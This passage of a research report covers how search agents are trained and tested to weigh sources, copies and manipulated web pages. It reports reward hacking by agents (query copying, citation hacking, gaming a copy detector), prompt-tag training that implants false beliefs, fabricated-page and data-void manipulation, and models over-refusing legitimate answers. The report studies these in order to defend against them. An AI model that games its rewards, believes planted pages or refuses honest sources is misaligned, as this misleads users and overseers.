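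The set also needs an example with only the first laboratory's test, again with a target of 80 percent. Without it, the model could learn to treat copying as a sign that a claim is false, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to treat a note about shared sources as a warning. In another example, a second independent laboratory should contradict the first, which brings the probability back to 50 percent. Otherwise the model could learn that more laboratories always make a claim more likely to be true.

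For the other two examples, the builder can keep the page and change the question. The new question can be how wide the inlet pipe is for Tarnbeck's page, and whether fire crews used the P40 for the flood article. The target is then a plain answer, and a model that has learned to distrust companies or skip short mentions will get it wrong.

A last example could contain two tests by the same laboratory. If the correlation between their results is 0.3, both are right 68.8 percent of the time and both are wrong 8.8 percent of the time. Two favorable results then give odds of

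0.688 / 0.088 ≈ 7.8

or 89 percent, between the targets for the copied and the independent pair. With only those two pairs to learn from, a model might sort every case into one or the other.

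## Source labels in pretraining and source rewards in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on paired examples comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers usually remove web addresses, authors and dates from that text before pretraining. As Ahdritz and Kleiman point out, the model then has to distinguish sources mostly by superficial features of style. Builders who control pretraining can keep the source attached to the text. Other builders can use reinforcement learning to reward a search agent for the quality of its answers and citations.

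### Putting the web address before each document

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MeCo. For the first 90 percent of training, each document begins with the domain it came from, in a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model is trained to predict the document but not this line, so it can learn what kind of text to expect from each publisher. The last 10 percent of training omits the line so that the model also works without it.

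A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 percent with the same amount of text and reached 56.7 percent only after 240 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found gains for several model sizes and collections of text.

The trained model also responded to domains in the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7 percent with no domain, 60.9 percent with the trivia site factmonster.com and 53.6 percent with the message board 4chan. The domain served as a cue for what kind of text to produce. The experiment didn't test whether the model would be more likely to accept a claim if it came from a retrieved factmonster.com page.

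Replacing every domain with a random string gave the same average of 56.7 percent. The model can therefore get the full benefit from labels that only show which documents belong together, without identifying the publishers. Such labels are little help in detecting shared origins, because a wire story on forty newspapers' websites would have forty different labels.

Later results are mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) put full web addresses before training documents and matched an ordinary model's score with 40 percent less text, but only when the prompt contained five worked examples. They couldn't reproduce MeCo's gains, perhaps because they used different data and testing software. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which they cite, found in experiments with artificial grammars that labels help only if the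 prompt is long enough to reveal what kind of text it is, and can make the model worse if the prompt is short.

Labels can also contain a judgment about the document. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-grained quality score sped up training about as much as a web address did, but rounding the score to three levels removed the benefit. The score measured educational value, so a manufacturer's clear guide to choosing a pump might well score higher than an engineer's table of meter readings.

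In August 2025, Ahdritz and Kleiman called models trained with source labels small proofs of concept, but *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters that trained with each document's content type, language, domain and source in front of the text. Its developers adopted the labels because earlier research had found that they make training more efficient, which does not mean that the model judges sources better.

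*MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping such labels in pretraining gave a modest, consistent benefit on news text, beyond that of adding them to the prompt later. It studied questions whose answers depend on location, and suggests extending the method to publication dates and types of source. A date label can help with "Who is the president?" because the correct answer changes over time. But whether the P40 pump uses 30 percent less electricity doesn't depend on who reports it, so a label that distinguishes Tarnbeck's website from a laboratory's report should change only how much each page counts as evidence.

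### Learning which document a fact came from

Labels can also teach a model to name its source from memory. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wrote 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the labeled documents, then used half of the documents to teach it to cite identifiers in its answers. They kept the other half for testing.

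When the identifier followed every sentence in training, the model cited the right document for 47.3 percent of the questions it answered correctly. Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of the document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document and not to individual facts. Khalifa and colleagues also tested copying facts into additional documents, which improved the model's answers but not its citations. Repetition can therefore help a model learn a claim without helping it learn the source.

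In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this with real web pages, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, using titles as identifiers. When they only added the title to the end of each passage, 2.4 percent of the model's citations for questions about scientific papers were correct. That share rose to 32.6 percent when they also trained the model on generated questions and answers that linked titles to facts in both directions. The extra material was seven times as long as the original documents.

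In a test on invented documents, repeating the original training raised the model's success at identifying a document from its full text (from 27.0 to 74.6 percent), but its success at identifying the document behind its own answer fell (from 7.8 to 6.0 percent).

Both projects treat the document as the source. If a model learned about a bridge closure from a newspaper that reprinted a news agency's story, it would get full credit for citing the newspaper. Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicate documents before training, and each fact in Khalifa and colleagues' main experiments appeared in only one document, so neither design can test whether a model would recognize that several documents share an origin.

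### Learning to trust marked text

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn how reliable a source is from ordinary training. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings. Some training examples were questions and answers about these people, such as one showing that "xyz" was a queen. Others began with one of two tags and stated who a string stood for, such as "xyz" being Cleopatra. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second tag never did.

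The model then trained on statements about new people, all of them correct, but without any questions and answers. A third of these statements had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new people better if their statements had the reliable tag. The first round of training had changed how much the model learned from each kind of statement. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs.

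The effect was also erratic. When asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better on statements with the new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In another version, where the tags were accurate only 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one.

A source counted as reliable in these experiments if it agreed with the rest of the training data. On the web, a source can also agree with the rest because other sources copied it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could mislead a model in the same way. RA-RAG's vote by source also has this weakness.

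More recently, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to believe whatever appeared inside a special tag in the prompt. On 50 facts from two datasets not used in training, belief rose from about 16 percent after 100 training facts to about 60 percent after 4,000. With reinforcement learning added, three model families believed 74 to 100 percent of these facts and stated them without citing the prompt. The effect also held when the tag contained a news article or policy document.

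A builder could use a tag like this to mark pages that someone has verified, but the system would have to remove the tag from retrieved text, because anyone could add it to a web page. Readers also need the model to say where the facts it repeats came from.

### What search agents get rewards for

In reinforcement learning, a search agent attempts the same question several times, and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. Early systems that learned to cite retrieved pages include OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which learned from human feedback, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), which supported its answers with quotations.

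Newer systems often use another language model as the judge. In *DR Tulu* (2025), every question has a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. The judge gives the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. Suppose a rubric on a bridge closure gives a weight of 1 to the date and 2 to the reason. An answer with the right date and half of the reason would then get

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.67

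*DEEPRUBRIC* uses a weighted average like this for half of its reward. Citation quality and correct formatting contribute 20 percent each, and sufficient use of search tools contributes the remaining 10 percent.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) splits a complicated question into statements that the agent has to establish. It rewards the agent for identifying the people or things involved, citing pages that support each statement, and connecting the supported statements to the final answer, so a lucky guess receives a smaller reward than a documented answer.

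*ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a model for finding the paper cited in a given scientific passage. This teaches the model to search for a particular source, but the cited paper isn't always where the claim originated. If the passage cited a review, a model that found the original trial would get no reward.

None of these reward formulas has a separate term for whether a source is independent of its subject, whether sources share an origin, or how deep a source is. A rubric could include such a criterion, because its author chooses criteria to suit the question. The instructions for rubric writers in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mention depth, but only in the sense of expert rather than superficial knowledge of the topic. An answer could meet that standard using only a company's technical documents.

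Two other approaches come closer to discounting copies. *Dr.Credit* (2026) rewards a search step for the support it adds to what the agent has already found, so a second copy of a wire story should earn little. But an independent test that confirms a known figure might also earn little, unless the rubric requires confirmation. The grading scheme in CSEG-Bench, by Zhao and colleagues, checks whether sources have separate origins. Using those grades directly as rewards would be a mistake, because adding a copy can raise the grade.

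### Counting websites or counting origins

Suppose an agent has to explain why the county closed the bridge in Aldmere, and the builder scores each attempt with this formula:

R = 0.5C + 0.2S + 0.2N + 0.1D

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. S is the share of citations that support their claims. N is the number of sources for the main claim divided by four, capped at 1. D is half the depth label, which runs from 0 to 2, of the most detailed supporting page. The weights are invented.

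All three attempts compared in the table give the correct answer with supporting citations. The builder can define N as the number of websites or the number of origins.

| Cited pages | Websites | Origins | Depth label | R, counting websites | R, counting origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper with the agency's story | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four newspapers with the agency's story | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
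| One newspaper with the agency's story, and a reporter's own detailed investigation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the builder counts websites, the second attempt gets

0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4/4 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95

It beats the attempt that found a separate investigation, although three of its four citations add no evidence.

A widely used training method called GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for attempts at the same question. When the reward counts websites, the average is 0.883. The attempt with four copies scores 0.067 above it and the one with the investigation scores 0.017 above it, so training reinforces the attempt with copies four times as strongly. When the reward counts origins, the average is 0.833, the attempt with the investigation scores 0.067 above it, and the other two score 0.033 below it.

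An answer that relies on a fact with a single origin, such as a census count, can't get full marks for N. This does no harm if every attempt cites only the census, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. But an attempt that presents an outdated estimate as a second origin would score higher. The builder can prevent this by dividing N by the number of genuine origins known for that question instead of by four.

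The formula also does not account for whether a source has a stake in the subject. For a question about the P40's electricity use, Tarnbeck's product page would count as an origin and get the full score for depth. The builder could exclude the subject's own pages from N when the subject has a reason to exaggerate. The depth term should apply only to questions that need detail, or the agent will learn to avoid a one-line notice that correctly gives a date.

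### How agents exploit a reward

Agents readily find weaknesses in a reward. *SAGE* (2025) reports "pervasive reward hacking" by agents that were supposed to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. The search system already performed well on the original questions, so the agents quickly learned to copy them unchanged and collect a high reward. *SAGE* then penalized queries identical to the question, though an agent might still avoid that penalty by changing one word.

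Rewards for citations can be exploited much like the reward for search results in this case. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards an agent if its cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. The easiest way to earn this reward is to cite everything the search returned, which the paper calls "citation hacking". The judge therefore deducts points for irrelevant citations. This deters indiscriminate citing, but an agent could still cite four copies of the agency's story about the bridge without losing points, because all four are relevant.

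Counting origins instead of websites gives the agent an incentive to look for copies that the detector misses. The detector missed 8 percent of the lightly edited reprints in Metales and colleagues' test. If each of the three extra newspapers has an 8 percent chance of counting as a new origin, the four copies count as 1.24 origins on average. Their expected reward is 0.812, slightly more than the 0.80 for citing one newspaper. Deducting 0.01 for every copy the detector recognizes would lower the expected reward to about 0.78.

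That deduction would have little effect on stories that journalists had rewritten, because the test that compares names and numbers missed 83 percent of the ordinary reuse in Metales and colleagues' sample. At that rate, the four newspapers would count as about 3.5 origins and earn an expected reward of 0.92, more than the separate investigation would earn. The agent could learn to cite heavily rewritten stories from the higher rewards alone, without understanding the detector.

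### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The correctness term has a different weakness. It pays the same for a right answer whether the agent found strong evidence or trusted a rumor that happened to be true. The builder could instead have the agent state a probability p that the claim is true, and replace C with

1 − (outcome − p)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Over many questions, this reward is highest when the stated probability matches how often such claims are true.

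Suppose one laboratory has tested a pump, a magazine has reported on the test, and the claim has an 80 percent chance of being true. An agent that recognizes the copy and answers 80 percent earns an average of 0.84. An agent that mistakes the magazine for a second laboratory answers 94 percent and earns an average of 0.82. The reward therefore penalizes double counting without requiring the builder to detect the copy.

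But the difference of 0.02 is small. A single question can change the reward much more, since a false claim earns the first agent 0.36 and the second 0.12. The builder would need a large set of questions with known answers, including enough copied claims that proved false.

An option to abstain can have a similar effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one and a separate reward for declining to answer. If that separate reward were 0.85, the agent should answer only when it has more than an 85 percent chance of being right. With one laboratory's result, its chance is 80 percent, so it should decline. An agent that counted the magazine as a second laboratory would overestimate its chance and answer, receiving 0.80 on average instead of 0.85.

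## Checking a trained model before and after release

A model can score better on a source test after training without having learned to judge sources. It may have memorized which outlets to trust, or become more doubtful of everything. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes human readers with two terms that are also useful for models. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells sound claims from unsound ones. The criterion is how readily the reader trusts claims in general, and it is the only one of the two that changes when a model becomes more doubtful of everything.

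A tester can tell these possibilities apart with pages on which they lead to different answers.

| Test page | Learned judgment | Memorized outlet list | Habit of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown laboratory with no stake reports a true measurement | Accepts it | Doubts it | Doubts it |
| A famous newspaper reprints a company's press release | Attributes it to the company | Accepts it | Doubts it |
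| A second page changes from a copy to a separate test | Becomes more confident | Doesn't change | Hardly changes |

The third row needs matched pairs like those in the P40 training examples, where the two members of a pair differ only in who did the measuring. The tester should also hold back whole types of source before training begins. If the training pages came from newspapers, laboratories and companies, the test could use court records and union newsletters. Schuster and colleagues did this when they trained on newspapers and private individuals and tested on government agencies and social media users.

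### How much an outlet's name outweighs the evidence

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, measured this in vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B screenshots of the same six articles under eight mastheads and asked whether each was a credible news source. The probability of "yes" was about 99.8 percent under the New York Times masthead and 1 percent under the National Enquirer's.

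Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. The model gave the poorly sourced version about an 83 percent probability of "yes" under a trusted masthead, and the well-sourced version only 27 percent under a distrusted one. The masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as the evidence. Some of the masthead's influence is reasonable because the question was about the news source, not the article's claims. But the model could recognize good sourcing, since its answer depended on the text and hardly at all on the masthead when they asked whether the article cited specific sources.

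The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. But it rated the Daily Mail as credible and placed it above the Daily Mirror, contrary to those ratings. A model that relies on a memorized list repeats such errors for every article the outlet publishes.

The masthead outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models tested, with ratios from 0.44 to 3.44. Showing only the web domain had a similar effect in four of them, so removing the logo won't solve the problem. A named author had much less influence. An instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the masthead's effect by 89 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The instruction is useful for diagnosis but is a poor permanent fix, because a model that ignores the outlet also ignores its track record and any stake it has in the subject.

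### True claims with one honest source

To measure over-discounting, the tester needs true claims from a single source in a position to know, such as a museum's page on its opening hours or the only newspaper that covered a council vote. An answer that gives the hours "according to the museum" counts as accepting the claim, while one that omits the hours or tells the user not to trust them counts as rejecting it.

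*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite errors in two models that had both resisted manipulation well. In ten scenarios, a user wanted an add-on, or "skill", for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills in eight scenarios and gave no useful answer in any of the ten, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. When the researchers added three fabricated pages recommending an invented skill, Claude rejected the skill every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and supplied the installation command.

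Claude would have scored perfectly on a test with only fabricated pages. Its excessive doubt may be specific to OpenClaw, since Claude wrongly rejected none of 11 other legitimate tools in a small follow-up. When four scenarios were changed so that the skill could only read information, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still failed to give a useful answer in three quarters of cases.

Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) report a more extreme case in *Counter-GEO-Bench*. Their benchmark has 247 questions, each with three versions of one source page: the original, an honest rewrite designed to be more visible to AI search, and a similar rewrite with a false claim added. One defense, NeMo Self-Check, has the model compare its draft answer with the retrieved passages. With Llama 4 Scout, it cut the attack success rate from 54.7 to 0.4 percent. But when the pages were the originals, the model also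 refused 98.4 percent of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 82.4 to 1.8 percent.

A filter can also make false claims more persuasive. With Granite Guardian, a filter for harmful content, Llama 4 Scout's answers became worse on 74 questions and better on 57. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing honest passages that contradicted the false claim.

### Unfamiliar attacks, languages and regions

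Zheng and colleagues also trained their own detector, C-GEO Guard, on false rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It lowered the average success rate across three models from 55.7 to 29.2 percent, with almost no change in accuracy on honest pages. (A hedged false claim counts as half a success.)

On unfamiliar material, the detector reduced attacks less when the instructions for writing false pages changed than when only the model writing them changed. When GPT-5.5 wrote the pages from the same instructions, the detector reduced attacks on Qwen3.5 by 60 percent, but accuracy on honest rewrites fell from 86.8 to 82.6 percent. With newly written instructions, it reduced attacks by only 32 percent, possibly because these instructions no longer required the false claim to appear at least three times. Testing only with a different model would therefore have overestimated the detector's protection against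 new attacks.

Tests in other languages can also mislead. Liao and Cao translated their articles into Chinese and Spanish and found almost the same ranking of outlets, but they left the outlets' names unchanged. Their result shows that the model recognizes the BBC's name in a Spanish article, but not that it can judge a regional newspaper in Bolivia. Żatuchin studied 128 brands across 13 languages but counted citations, not errors of judgment. A useful test would pair true claims from honest local outlets with false claims from local businesses and report errors separately for each language.

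Regions with little press coverage need both kinds of claim because a single false page can easily get into a model's answers there. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 data voids, topics on which the web has little reliable content, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The pages appeared in the answers in 31 percent of all conditions, and in 42.3 percent when search engines could find them more easily. Only 26.8 percent of the pages that the answers cited or used came with a warning. Asking in a skeptical tone helped only slightly.

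A model trained to doubt every obscure page would do well on that test, but it would also reject the only newspaper report of a village election. The tester should therefore include both honest and dishonest pages on equally obscure topics.

### Long answers

Forced choices are easy to score, but users mostly read full answers. When Liu and colleagues had six models choose between two prepared answers, showing a passage four times instead of once moved the choice by 9 to 52 percentage points. Three of the models also wrote a yes-or-no answer with a sentence of explanation, and repetition moved those answers by 16 to 21 points. The effect extends beyond forced choices, though these answers were far shorter than a research report.

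Longer answers can include false information without endorsing the main false claim. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it moved from a reference answer toward what the manipulator wanted. Under their strongest form of manipulation, 15 percent of answers that didn't recommend the manipulator's product still scored at least 0.3. A tester should therefore check each statement in a long answer as well as its conclusion.

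A different model or a person should grade the trained model's answers. On questions about consumer technology, models gave their own successfully manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61, while an outside grader gave the same answers 0.30.

### Coordinated publishing aimed at AI answers

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means changing web pages so that AI systems are more likely to use or cite them. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023). Guerra and colleagues report that Aggarwal's team took pages ranked fifth in search results and more than doubled their presence in answers with one kind of rewriting. Honest publishers use these methods too, so signs of optimization don't prove that a page is false.

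Chen and colleagues built a test called SearchGEO to measure the harmful version. They placed fabricated pages among saved search results for 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted how often 13 models recommended the manipulator's product or service. The manipulation's overall success rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

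| Fabricated material in the search results | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Text hidden from human readers, in two versions | 0.3% and 2.4% |
| A search preview that doesn't match its page | 1.2% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages | 24.8% |
| An "institution", a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

In the most successful material, two of the three pages cited the first, so their shared origin was visible. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 39 to 55 to 77 percent as the number of apparently independent pages went from one to three. Repeating a single page made almost no difference. As with the papers on clinical trials, a test that used only exact copies would miss this problem. These figures apply only when the pages reach the search results, so they don't measure how often manipulation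 succeeds on the live web.

Networks of sites that repeat state propaganda might also influence answers, either by flooding the web with copies or by being the only sites that cover a topic (a data void). Guerra and colleagues cite a study in which Alyukov and colleagues attributed the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids rather than flooding. If that is right, removing copies would help little, because one page from the network would remain. The tester should try one page from the network and then many copies, each with and without an independent report. The model should attribute the claim to the network when no other source is available, and further copies shouldn't change its answer.

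Defenses need the same tests. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies pages rewritten to attract citations without changing their facts, which fact-checking can't catch. Its system, GEO Defender, moves such pages down the ranking and gives the model written guidance on using the rest. It reduced average attack success from 50.3 to 6.2 percent and preserved 94.1 percent of the model's use of ordinary evidence. It also worked on attacks absent from its 36 training examples. The 5.9 percent loss falls on honest pages, and a builder should check whether those pages belong mostly to small publishers.

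An instruction in the prompt was less effective. Chen and colleagues told three models to examine sources, compare them and look for signs of injected text. The attack's success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7.

### What Google changed in 2026

Google's spam policies, which have explicitly covered AI answers since May, prohibit mass-producing pages by swapping synonyms or translating existing text. They also prohibit creating several sites to hide the scale of such an operation. But the policy on site reputation lists wire services and syndicated news as acceptable, which is sensible for a spam rule but means that a model still has to recognize ordinary copies itself. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that enforcement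 is also difficult, citing a paper from Cornell Tech.

*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an analysis by the search marketing specialist Lily Ray, who found that AI Overviews cited lists in which companies rank themselves first 38 percent less than before. The company that published the list was also missing from 83 percent of the AI answers that used its page, so a citation often didn't produce a recommendation. We can't tell from the drop whether the policy caused it. In *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, Schwartz (2026) reports that Google's John Mueller said in late October that the company's systems would eventually catch up with such tactics, but a builder releasing a model now can't rely on that.

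### An acceptance table for 200 claims

Suppose a builder tests an invented model on 200 claims, 50 for each kind of error, and sets limits before training.

| Error | Before training | After training | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a false claim from one page whose publisher has a stake | 25 (50%) | 7 (14%) | 20% |
| Rejects a true claim from one honest source | 5 (10%) | 18 (36%) | 15% |
| Counts a copy as confirmation | 30 (60%) | 12 (24%) | 25% |
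| Dismisses an independent report as a copy | 6 (12%) | 9 (18%) | 20% |
| All errors | 66 (33%) | 46 (23%) | |

Average accuracy rose from 67 to 77 percent, but the model should fail the check because it now rejects more than a third of true claims from honest sources. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If 80 percent of users' questions involve a true claim with one honest source, 10 percent a false claim, and 5 percent each of the other two cases, the error rate rises from 17 to 32 percent.

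The first two rows show how much of the change is only doubt. Before training, the model accepted 90 percent of the true claims and 50 percent of the false ones. Sensitivity is the distance between these percentages after converting each to a position on a normal curve, written z:

before: z(0.90) − z(0.50) = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28

after: z(0.64) − z(0.14) = 0.36 − (−1.08) = 1.44

The model accepted 64 percent of the true claims and 14 percent of the false ones. If it had only become less likely to accept claims, with its sensitivity still at 1.28, it would have accepted 58 percent of the true claims while accepting the same share of false ones. Its improved ability to tell true claims from false ones therefore led it to accept only about three more of the 50 true claims.

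The builder should then look at where the rejected claims came from. Suppose half of the honest sources were of types used in training. If rejections rose from 2 to 3 among those and from 3 to 15 among the rest, the model has learned to distrust unfamiliar sources, and more examples from the outlets already used in training wouldn't fix that.

Small changes may be due to chance. For example, training might correct one error in the fourth row and introduce four. If training had no effect on that type of error, a split at least that uneven would still occur 38 percent of the time. The builder would need to test more claims before drawing a conclusion from that row.

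After release, the builder should repeat the test whenever the model, search tool, prompt or surrounding software changes. Chen and colleagues found that OpenClaw's default setup raised the success rate of pages imitating an institution by 31.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it by 11.4 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Like Chen and colleagues, the builder can insert test pages into saved search results to avoid putting false claims on the web. People should also review a sample of live answers, including those in which the model declined to answer, because reviewing only the cited claims would miss true ones that the model left out.
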